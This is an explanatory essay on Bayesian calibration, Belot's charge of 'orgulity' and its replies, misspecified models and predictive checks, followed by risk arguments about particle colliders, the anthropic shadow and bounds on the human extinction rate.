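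Dawid described an even simpler climate, in which it snows if and only if the forecast chance of snow is below 50%. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, notes that forecasters who partly randomize their forecasts can stay calibrated in some versions of this problem, but not if the weather can respond to the forecast itself.

Real weather does not respond to forecasts, although mortgage lenders did respond to the models that investors used. A few contrived sequences would not matter much, but the statistician Mark Schervish then showed that every forecaster fails on uncountably many. Dawid replied that these must still be sparse in some sense, because the forecaster's own prior gives all of them together a probability of zero. Belot aimed to undermine this reply.

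### Belot's charge of pride

Belot judges how many sequences there are in a different way, using topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness without measuring distances. A game illustrates the idea, with two players building an infinite sequence of snowy and snowless days by taking turns to add as many days as they like. The first player wants a sequence on which a certain forecaster is calibrated, and the second wants to prevent this. On each turn, the second player adds a snowy day whenever the forecast chance of snow is below 50% and a snowless day otherwise. She continues until the average error on either the low-forecast days or the high-forecast days is at least 0.25 in size. The first player can reduce the error on the next turn, but the second can always increase it again, so the average error never settles at zero.

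Mathematicians call a set "meagre" if the second player can always keep the sequence out of it, and they call a property "typical" if it holds for every sequence outside some meagre set. For every forecaster, miscalibration is typical in this sense.

Belot (2013) makes a broader charge in *Bayesian Orgulity*, whose title uses an old word for pride. One of his problems is to decide whether an endless stream of digits is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block for ever. The digits might record, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet. Belot calls a reasoner open-minded about this if no finite amount of data could settle their opinion for good.

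*For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (Weatherson 2016) shows what happens to such a reasoner, using a prior that gives probability one half to the digits coming from a fair coin and divides the other half among periodic streams, with more for those that repeat short blocks. After the digits 01001001, the probability that the stream is periodic is about 80%. If the next digit is 1, which breaks the pattern, the probability drops to about 0.4%. If the same nine digits then appear twice more, it rises to 99.8%. Someone choosing the digits could keep breaking each pattern forever once the reasoner believed in it, and the reasoner would never settle on whether the stream was periodic. Belot proves that for every open-minded reasoner, streams that keep the reasoner unsettled in this way are typical. The reasoner's prior nevertheless gives them a total probability of zero.

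He objects that Bayesians must be certain of succeeding at this problem, and he faults their theory for "forbidding a reasonable epistemological modesty". He doesn't blame them for failing at it, since any other open-minded method also fails on typical streams.

A Bayesian reasoner is also as certain of reaching the truth in hard problems as in easy ones. A reasoner can learn the bias of a coin or a die from any prior that gives some weight to every small range of possible biases. Belot recounts that this is no longer enough when a process has infinitely many possible outcomes. The statistician David Freedman proved in the 1960s that typical priors then fail to find the truth in typical cases, although some well-chosen priors always succeed. Freedman also showed that for any two hypotheses there is a prior that does not rule out the first but leads a reasoner to the second when the first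 is true. A reasoner with such a prior is as sure of reaching the truth as someone estimating the bias of a coin.

### Which replies survive

In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) object that topology is a poor guide to what anyone should believe. The sequences in which half of all tosses are heads in the long run form a meagre set, so by a strict topological standard it would be immodest to expect a fair coin to come up heads half the time. In a topologically typical sequence, the share of heads swings forever between values close to 0 and values close to 1. A reasoner who gave probability zero to every meagre set would be certain of these swings whatever the data, which is more dogmatic than the belief Belot criticised.

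The snow game shows why typicality and probability can differ. Suppose a forecaster's first 1,000 low forecasts have an average error of zero, and the next ones are all just under 50%. The second player then needs about 1,000 snowy days in a row. If snow were as random as a coin toss, the chance of that would be about 1 in 10^301, but the rules let her have those days regardless of how improbable they are.

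Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think Cisewski and colleagues answered a claim that Belot had not made. On their reading, Belot needs only the weaker premise that reasoners should sometimes be allowed, but not required, to give a typical set of failures a positive probability. The fair coin is no objection to this version. They have more sympathy for Simon Huttegger, who questioned whether topology is relevant to rational belief at all, and they say that Belot's argument still lacks an explanation of when and why confidence should follow typicality. I have seen no such explanation in the replies, and without one the argument relies too heavily on the word "typical".

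Elga (2015) takes another route in *Bayesian humility*. He points out that Bayesians need not accept the axiom of countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Nielsen and Stewart explain the case against the rule with a lottery imagined by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which has one ticket for every whole number. If the lottery is fair, each ticket must have zero probability of winning. The zeros add up to zero, yet some ticket is certain to win. Anyone who thinks such a lottery could be fair has to drop the rule, and without it the theorems that require reasoners to be certain of success no longer hold in general.

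Elga's example, as Cisewski and colleagues describe it, involves two coins. One behaves like a coin with a 10% chance of heads for any finite number of tosses, but its long-run share of heads is 90%. The other does the reverse. A reasoner who sees about 10% heads becomes nearly sure that the long-run share is 90%. If the share stays at 10% for ever, the reasoner converges on the wrong answer, and Elga's reasoner gives such failures a positive probability. Cisewski and colleagues reply that this reasoner is always certain that the coin's behaviour has yet to change, and so remains confident at every stage of having the right answer.

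Nielsen and Stewart extended Elga's idea. They proved that a reasoner whose probabilities need not be countably additive can give positive probability to every typical set of failures, whatever probabilities the reasoner gives to finite stretches of data. This formally meets Belot's demand.

But *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) shows that this modesty may be useless. In one case that fits Nielsen and Stewart's first construction, a reasoner gives a 50% chance to the hypothesis that the share of ones will swing forever between 0 and 1. Once the data depart from one special sequence, this probability drops to zero and stays there. The reasoner therefore admits in advance to a 50% chance of ending up certain of a falsehood. Once certain, they can't distinguish their certainty from justified certainty, and they make the same decisions as someone who had never admitted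 any doubt. With the second construction, the reasoner is sure of the swings from the start and can never learn otherwise. The objection succeeds against both constructions because admitting fallibility helps only if it can affect a later decision.

Weatherson accepts Belot's charge against reasoners who use a single probability function. He suggests using a set of functions instead, and compares the set to a parliament, which can reasonably hold powers that none of its members should hold alone. He constructs a set that is open-minded about whether a stream is periodic and assigns at least a 50% chance to failing. This modesty disappears once some block has appeared twice and begun a third time, because every function in the set then assigns probability 1 to success. Weatherson also grants that nobody rational would hold this set of beliefs, but that doesn't undermine his use of it as proof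 that open-mindedness and modesty are compatible.

Later work has narrowed the dispute. *Pride and Probability* finds that success is typical for several natural classes of problem, but that every sufficiently complex class contains problems where it is not. Philosophers are still examining what countable additivity contributes, as in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026).

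Cisewski and colleagues would judge modesty by whether people with different priors come to agree as they share evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that they do, if they agree beforehand about which events have probability zero. This is a sensible test of whether someone responds to evidence, but it can't expose an assumption that everyone shares. For example, if two analysts both leave out the possibility of a nationwide fall in house prices, each year of calm data will bring them closer to agreement.

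Belot saw no special problem for practical statisticians, since their work has little to do with calibration in the infinite future. The practical mistake is to trust a prior because it assigns a high probability to its own calibration. Checking forecasts against results gives better evidence. Dawid cites a study in which Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated.

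### Two wrong answers about a coin

Dawid also showed that the forecaster's confidence is justified if the true process is among those the forecaster's model allows and some technical conditions hold. The forecasts will then almost certainly be calibrated in fact. If the model is misspecified, this result no longer applies, and more data can make the forecaster more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

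A reasoner tosses a fair coin but considers only two possible chances of heads, 40% and 60%, which they initially think equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After n tosses, the odds are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. For a fair coin, this difference averages zero, but its standard deviation is √n, which is 100 after 10,000 tosses. An unremarkable result of 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails therefore gives odds of 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17 to 1, in favour of 60%. With 4,950 heads and 5,050 tails, the odds favour 40% just as strongly.

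After 10,000 tosses, a reasoner in this position has about an 86% chance of being more than 99.9% sure of one wrong answer. They also fail Dawid's test, because they keep giving heads a probability of nearly 60%, or nearly 40%, while heads come up half the time.

The statistician Robert Berk described the general pattern in 1966. Under broad conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on whichever of the allowed hypotheses are closest to the truth. Distance here is the average of log(true probability / hypothesis's probability) over outcomes of the true process. For the coin, both hypotheses are at a distance of 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6), or about 0.02 per toss. Since neither is closer, the reasoner's belief depends on the random excess of heads or tails, which grows large enough to make the reasoner nearly certain of one hypothesis.

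Ziheng Yang and Tianqi Zhu argued in 2018 that the same thing happens when biologists use DNA to work out how species are related. Each possible evolutionary tree comes with a simplified model of how DNA changes, so every hypothesis is somewhat wrong. If three trees are equally wrong, a sensible method would give each a probability of one third. Yang and Zhu showed that with large data sets, Bayesian comparison of equally wrong models can instead give one of them a probability close to 100%. They suggested this may be a major reason studies report implausibly high probabilities for particular trees.

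They also found that if one model is slightly less wrong, the method eventually favors it, but may become overconfident before it becomes reliable. For example, suppose the coin's true chance of heads is 50.5%, which makes 60% a slightly better answer than 40%. The table gives the chance that the reasoner is more than 99% sure of the worse answer.

| Tosses | Chance of being over 99% sure of the worse answer |
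|---|---|
| 100 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 13% |
| 100,000 | less than 0.1% |

Between 100 and 1,000 tosses, collecting more data makes a confident mistake about twice as likely.

The reasoner would have avoided the original error by giving the truth even a tiny probability. If the reasoner had given a one-in-a-million chance to the coin being fair, then after 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses the odds in favour of a fair coin over a 60% one would be more than 10^70 to 1. Dawid discusses what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which says never to give a real possibility a probability of zero. Following this rule is enough in the coin example because every toss helps to distinguish the truth from the alternatives.

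### Checking a model against its own data

A reasoner whose hypotheses leave out the truth may still notice that something is wrong. In a 2013 article on the philosophy of Bayesian statistics, Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued that statisticians should test their models as well as update them. One such test is a posterior predictive check, in which the statistician repeatedly draws a parameter value from the posterior and uses it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one. If the real data look very different from the simulated data in some important respect, the model has a problem.

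The check works well for the coin. A reasoner who is nearly certain of 60% would simulate sets of 10,000 tosses with about 6,000 heads, with a standard deviation of about 50. The real set has 5,050 heads, 19 standard deviations lower. Bayes' rule did not reveal this mismatch because it only compares the allowed hypotheses with one another, and 40% fits these tosses even worse than 60%.

Such a check can detect almost nothing wrong when the record is failure-free. After 1,000 clean steps in the two-regime system, an observer with a uniform prior would simulate new runs of 1,000 steps and find no failures in half of them, so the real record looks ordinary. The model appears to fit even better when the observer is more overconfident. With the Beta(0.01, 1) prior, which led to an estimate 5,000 times too low, 99.3% of the simulated runs are clean. With Haldane's prior, whose estimate was ten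 times lower still, 99.95% are clean.

Checking other features of the record doesn't help. Failures in the two-regime system cluster, unlike those in the observer's model, but a record with no failures can't show clustering. An analyst with ten calm years of mortgage data has the same problem, even with thousands of defaults to study, because simulated defaults from the independent model would match the real ones in every respect. A predictive check can reveal a model's errors only about the conditions present in the data.

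Cromwell's rule still helps here, though less than it did with the coin. Suppose the observer starts by giving a 1% chance to the correct description of the two regimes and 99% to a constant failure probability with the Beta(0.01, 1) prior. Both fit a clean record well, so after 1,000 steps the 1% has only fallen to about 0.7%. That 0.7% raises the number of failures the observer expects over the next 100,000 steps from 1 to about 34. The true expected number is 4,950, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about 150 instead of 5,000. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the initial 1% and the assumed failure rate in the harsh regime, neither of which the observer could have got from the record.

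### Beliefs that caution protects

A reasoner who acts as well as observes can keep a false belief by avoiding whatever would test it. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 how extreme this can be, using AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had devised. AIXI chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Its prior gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, so its model is not misspecified if the real environment is one of these.

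Leike and Hutter constructed a prior that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary computable policy, such as always doing nothing. The prior gives every computable environment some probability, but gives most to one in which the first departure from the policy brings zero reward forever. The agent follows the policy as long as it expects at least a small reward from doing so. While it does, its observations are equally likely in an environment where departing is disastrous and in an otherwise identical one where departing is harmless, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between the two unchanged.

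For example, an agent earns half a point a day by staying in one room. It believes there is a 99% chance that leaving would reduce its reward to zero forever, and a 1% chance that leaving would earn it a full point a day. It expects 0.01 points a day from leaving, so it stays. If leaving is harmless, the agent loses half of its possible reward, and after a million days it still puts the chance of disaster at 99%.

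This agent can be perfectly calibrated about everything it observes. It predicts that it will receive half a point each day, and it does, so neither Dawid's critic nor a predictive check would find a fault. Unlike the Space Shuttle managers, who underestimated the danger, it greatly overestimates it. A person in the same position might take the uneventful record as proof that caution works, although the record would look the same if caution were unnecessary.

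The agent's refusal to explore depends on its belief that the harm would be permanent. If it thought that leaving would lose it one day's reward at most, a single trial would have a 99% chance of losing half a point and a 1% chance of gaining half a point on every remaining day. The trial would be worth making if the agent had more than 99 days left. When the feared harm is permanent, the trial is too risky for the agent to run itself, so it needs evidence from elsewhere, such as seeing another agent leave a similar room unharmed.

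## The Earth's survival as evidence in the particle collider debate

This problem arose with particle colliders, which accelerate two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. Some critics feared that a collision could destroy the Earth, a risk nobody can test by trial and error. Physicists replied mainly that similar collisions had already happened in nature and the Earth had survived.

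The fears concern things that may not exist. A collision might create a microscopic black hole that slowly swallows the planet. It might create a strangelet, a lump of matter that converts the atomic nuclei it touches into more of itself. Or it might set off vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and a bubble of the new state spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches.

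### Cosmic rays as earlier trials

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the atmosphere with more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, compared them with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the CERN laboratory near Geneva was about to switch on. Its designers planned to collide protons at 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV) each. A cosmic ray that hits a stationary proton needs about 100,000 TeV to match such a collision, because most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward.

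More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with enough energy to match the LHC's collisions have struck the Earth since it formed. CERN expected about 10^17 collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The equivalent number is about a billion for the Sun and about 10^31 for all the stars in the visible universe.

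The Earth has survived natural collisions equivalent to 100,000 collider programmes, so by the rule of three, the chance of disaster per programme is below about 1 in 33,000. The Sun has survived the equivalent of a billion programmes, which lowers the bound to about 1 in 300 million. But the argument behind these bounds may contain a mistake, such as treating natural and artificial collisions as equally dangerous. Also, nobody could have made the argument if the Earth had not survived.

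### When the argument may be flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. If the disaster happens, the argument is either sound or flawed, so P(X) is the probability of X and A together plus the probability of X and not A together. The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

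P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds 10^−9 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion, to the reader's estimate. The case where it is flawed adds 10^−3 × 10^−3, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, as in the earlier example of an aircraft's safety case.

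An unknown mistake could raise a reported risk of one in a billion far more than it could lower it, because the figure is already close to zero. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, for ordinary risks, a mistake could just as well have made the risk look too high. In the example, if a flawed argument meant there was no danger at all, the total would be only 0.1% lower than the reported figure. If it meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the total would be a thousand times higher.

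Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the doubt can never be removed. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument can reduce it. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is still 1 in 1,000 when both are flawed, the second term falls to 1 in a billion. But independence is as hard to establish for arguments as for separately written versions of a program.

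They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even someone who is 90% sure that they are wrong, and that reports can be taken at face value, should put the risk in the example at about one in 10 million, which is a hundred times the reported figure.

### How often experts make mistakes

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments fail. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but researchers using a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Retractions miss many serious errors, so the true rate of flawed papers is probably higher. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of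 the statistical results contained errors, and audits have found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets.

Most of these errors are too small to overturn a conclusion, and physicists may be more careful than the people in these studies, so the figures don't establish the chance of a fatal flaw in a collider safety report. But they make it hard to believe that the chance is anywhere near one in a billion.

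To make the chance of a flaw easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general science, such as Newton's laws. The model applies it to a particular case, for example by deciding which planets affect an asteroid's path. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculations are correct, then

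P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C),

assuming that slips in calculation are unrelated to the other two. With probabilities of 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the argument has a 1.2% chance of failing somewhere.

Each part has failed in practice. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from within.

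An argument with more steps is more likely to contain an error. The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) relied on a study that put the chance of a dangerous strangelet below two in a billion per year. The study estimated how many strangelets cosmic rays would make in space, and how many stars would explode after absorbing them. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the study's argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole study would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

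The black hole debate gives some idea of how reliable collider safety arguments have been. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. CERN reported in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once by Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but no experiment had confirmed. The next year, a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned a new argument.

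Johnson suggests that a conclusion that stays the same while its reasons change may be a sign of bias. Most of the available experts worked for CERN or with people who did, and four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review belonged to CERN's theory division. In 2010 Ellis called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". He said physicists could always answer the new worries with the cosmic-ray argument, but the public was still entitled to see CERN demonstrate this. That position is reasonable if the cosmic-ray argument is sound, but it also means that the people who checked the argument did not expect to find anything wrong with it.

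### Black holes that would not stop

The simple version of the cosmic-ray argument has a gap. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so some of what they produce may move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Whatever a cosmic ray produces keeps most of the ray's momentum and may fly straight through the planet. The natural collisions therefore differ from the artificial ones in how likely a black hole is to stay in the Earth, which is what might make it dangerous.

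In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) calculated which black holes would stop inside the Earth or the Sun. Electrically charged black holes would lose energy to the matter around them. The Earth could stop those with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun could stop those well above 100 TeV, so the survival of both is good evidence that charged black holes are harmless. Neutral black holes would interact only through gravity and pass through both. The Earth could have survived any number of these passages, so its survival is not evidence about what would happen if a neutral black hole stayed inside.

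White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop neutral black holes that the Earth and Sun could not. A white dwarf packs about the mass of the Sun into a ball roughly the size of the Earth. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast these black holes would grow, which depends on the distance at which gravity changes from the stronger form it would have in extra dimensions to its familiar form. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer to grow to a dangerous size than the solar system will last. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that have lasted a billion years or more. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every distance.

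Giddings and Mangano made the assumptions least favourable to their conclusion. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in stars, and that cosmic rays consist mostly of heavy nuclei, which would produce fewer black holes than protons would.

Ord and colleagues praised this way of building a safety case. For a disaster to happen, black holes would have to survive Hawking evaporation yet lose their electric charge through a process that depends on much the same quantum principles. They would also have to grow quickly in the Earth without destroying dense stars. The evidence from stars holds even if the theory of Hawking radiation is wrong.

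The three arguments are only partly independent, however. Mangano also co-wrote the safety review, and several steps rely on the same theories of gravity. Even a small chance of a mistake common to all three arguments could exceed the chance that all three fail for separate reasons.

Ord and colleagues still didn't think the 2008 review settled the question. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the review had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good argument for assuming it was that low.

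They offered no argument that it was higher, either, and their case is weaker here. Even if the calculation about white dwarfs were wrong, a disaster would still require space to have extra dimensions of the right kind, and black holes to form, fail to evaporate and lose their charge. Someone who finds those conditions very unlikely can reasonably put the chance of disaster given a flaw far below 0.15%. The formula shows where the remaining risk lies, but the most important number in it, the chance of disaster given a flaw, has to be estimated separately.

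The Earth's survival since the LHC started adds almost no evidence about whether the collider has produced a stable black hole. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, find that even in the fastest scenarios, a black hole would need at least about 100,000 years to consume the Earth, so we would see no damage in the first decade or two whether or not one was growing.

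The dense-star argument has to be redone for each more powerful machine. For a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, the survival of white dwarfs again excludes stable charged black holes. It excludes neutral ones only if gravity becomes strong below 7.3 TeV, which leaves "some loophole" above that energy. Theory still predicts that all such black holes would evaporate, but there is less evidence independent of that theory than there is for the LHC.

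Ellis and colleagues based their argument about strangelets on measurements of collisions between heavy nuclei at earlier colliders, not on the survival of the Earth or any other body. They compared the chance of producing a strangelet to that of making an ice cube in a furnace, because a strangelet would be about as fragile as an ordinary nucleus and the collisions reach temperatures above a trillion degrees. The LHC's collisions are at least as hot as those at RHIC, an earlier collider, and leave less of the material that a strangelet needs.

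### The anthropic shadow

Even if the physics is right and natural collisions are a fair test, a selection effect remains, because nobody would be here to observe the result if cosmic rays had destroyed the Earth.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes estimates of catastrophic risks systematically too low. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance (P) of occurring in a given period, and humanity's ancestors have a 10% chance (Q) of surviving it if it does.

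Suppose there are 2,000 planets like the Earth, and an eruption occurs on half of them. Life that can lead to observers survives on 100 of the 1,000 planets with an eruption and on all of the others. Of the 1,100 planets that end up with observers, 100 have an eruption in their past, or 1 in 11. The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times higher. If P is the chance of an eruption and Q is the chance that such life survives one, the share of surviving planets with an eruption in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). This share falls towards zero as Q does, for any P below 1.

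Ćirković and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the region of history that no observer could find in their own past. They conclude that for events certain to extinguish humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". On that basis, they call the first use of the cosmic-ray argument partially misleading. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued in 1983 that colliders would not trigger vacuum decay because cosmic rays had not.

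The anthropic shadow should matter most for dangers that people judge mainly from the Earth's own record. Ćirković and colleagues think it may be visible in the ages of impact craters, since the largest craters are all old, apart from the one that dates from the end of the dinosaurs. This is weak evidence, because large impacts are so rare that a short recent period would probably contain none anyway. Astronomers can also count asteroids directly, and our survival does not bias that count.

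### Bounds that allow for the selection effect

One way to avoid the problem is to look at objects whose destruction we would have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, note that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter. Astronomers have also seen planets pass in front of other stars, which would not have been visible if the planets had collapsed, and they know of many stars more than 10 billion years old. White dwarfs provide the same kind of evidence in the black hole argument.

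This method does not work for vacuum decay. A bubble of decayed vacuum would expand at the speed of light, so no one could see it before it reached them. Everyone still alive would therefore see no bubbles, however many there were.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If vacuum decay strikes a region once every τ years on average, the region survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). A planet can form late only if its region has survived until then. If decay were frequent, most observers would therefore live on planets that formed early.

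The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 60 times less likely to last 9.1 billion years than to last five billion. If τ were ten billion years, it would be only about 1.5 times less likely. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this effect with an estimate of when habitable planets form. They found that τ is above 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and above 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. The second figure gives their bound of about one catastrophe per billion years.

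To apply this limit to colliders, they cited the RHIC safety report's estimate that dangerous natural events would be at least 1,000 times as frequent as artificial ones. Dividing the limit of one in a billion per year by 1,000 puts the chance of a collider disaster at no more than one in a trillion per year.

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), the physicist Adrian Kent objected that a black hole or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after it has formed. For such dangers, a planet's chance of surviving its first 4.6 billion years is the same whether it formed early or late, so its formation date provides no evidence about them. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay, which could also destroy a region before any planet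 formed there.

Kent also objected that, under sufficiently cautious assumptions, natural events might be only ten times as frequent as artificial ones, which would raise the bound to one in 10 billion per year. He disputed that one in a trillion was "reassuringly small" when the loss would include all future generations. At that risk, the expected loss among people alive at the time would have been about 0.006 lives a year, so this disagreement is mostly about how to count people who might live later.

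### Two hundred thousand years of human survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how high the risk from all natural causes could be, including unknown ones. If the chance of extinction is μ per year, the chance that humanity lasts t years is e^(−μt). Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, it would have had a 10% chance of lasting that long, so they treat this rate as a likely upper bound. They treat 1 in 14,000 as a nearly certain upper bound, because the chance of lasting that long would then have been one in a million. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the likely bound to 1 in 870,000.

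They then considered whether the selection effect could have distorted these bounds. A species needs time to develop language and science before anyone can study its past, so every scientist will find a fairly long record of survival. They found that the distortion is usually small. Suppose that science would normally take a million years to appear, but species die out after 1,000 years on average. The few species that develop science before dying out will do so unusually fast, typically in about 1,000 years, and their scientists will find a short record. A long record is therefore still evidence of a low rate. If science depends on a single chance event, the bounds change by a factor of less than two, however rare that event is.

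The distortion becomes severe only if science can almost never appear early. In the extreme case, science always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop, so every species that develops it has survived that long, and its record is uninformative about the risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If species died out after 10,000 years on average, the chance of lasting 200,000 would be about 1 in 500 million. (They give 1 in 200 million, which is a small error.) It would be strange to accept that much luck in survival but rule out a species developing science early by luck. The timing of human development has also varied, with some communities in Africa making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

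Records of other species support the bounds and are less subject to the selection effect. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The highest estimate for mammals gives a species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out in a given year. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years.

These bounds apply only to dangers that are no greater now than they were for our ancestors, which excludes nuclear war and engineered diseases. They are also too loose to settle the collider debate. Even an annual risk of 1 in 870,000 would mean an expected loss of about 7,500 lives a year in a population of 6.5 billion.

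### Whether the shadow exists

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that none of these corrections was needed. People should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence. The survival of life is part of that evidence, and it counts against high risks.

In the volcano example, suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. They compare two values of P, the observed rate of 1 in 11 and the 5.5 times higher rate of 1 in 2. As before, each eruption has a 90% chance of being fatal.

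Given that life survived, a single eruption is 3.9 times more likely if P is 1 in 2 than if it is 1 in 11, because survivors tend to come from histories with few eruptions. Ćirković and colleagues describe this effect. But survival through all 11 periods is 281 times more likely if P is 1 in 11 (a 39% chance) than if it is 1 in 2 (0.14%). Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives 72, so survival and the single eruption together favour the lower rate by 72 to 1. One head in 11 coin tosses would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over an even chance by the same amount.

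Thomas therefore thinks that people who correct for the anthropic shadow neglect a base rate. They take survival for granted when they ask what the eruptions show, and forget that survival had already made a high eruption rate improbable.

Thomas argues that our existence is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, because we are more likely to exist if they are. Comparisons with ordinary sampling errors can hide this. Someone who catches only large fish in a wide-meshed net has learned little about the small ones. But if the net's maker had chosen the mesh to catch every fish in the pond, the wide holes would be evidence that the pond has no small fish. Thomas likens our existence to this second net.

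To test whether it matters that our existence depends on the outcome, Thomas imagines a Martian called Jill who has watched the Earth from safety. Jill could have seen a fatal eruption on Earth and did not, so she clearly has evidence that such eruptions are rare. A person on Earth who knows the same history has the same evidence, except for knowing "I am on Earth" where Jill knows "I am on Mars". Thomas sees no reason why that difference should affect anyone's estimate of the danger from volcanoes.

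The same reasoning changes the earlier results. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model, the chance that humans have developed science by now, given that they have survived, does not depend on the extinction rate. That chance therefore cancels out, and the uncorrected bounds stand. For vacuum decay, Thomas uses the full 13.7 billion years that our region has lasted since the Big Bang. Applying the rule of three to that age gives a 95% bound on τ of 4.5 billion years instead of 2.5 billion.

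The remaining dispute is about how to reason from facts about who and where one is. Thomas relies on the principle that people should normally match their probabilities to the chances they know, which *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021) develops in detail. But philosophers disagree about whether the two should match before or after someone learns which observer they are, and when the number of observers depends on chance, they can't always match at both points. Thomas expects this step to be controversial.

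A forum essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, concludes that the shadow appears only if there are a very large number of planets with observers and people compare themselves with a very specific group of those observers. Suppose that each period brings a 50% chance of destruction and that new generations appear only on surviving planets. Across many planets, only about one observer in 1,000 belongs to the tenth generation. People who find themselves in the tenth generation therefore have evidence against so high a risk if they compare themselves with observers from every generation. But if they compare themselves only with others in the tenth, everyone in the group has survived ten periods whatever the risk, so their survival is not evidence about it. Bostrom has argued that conclusions of this kind deserve respect only if they do not depend much on the choice of group, and the shadow depends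 heavily on that choice.

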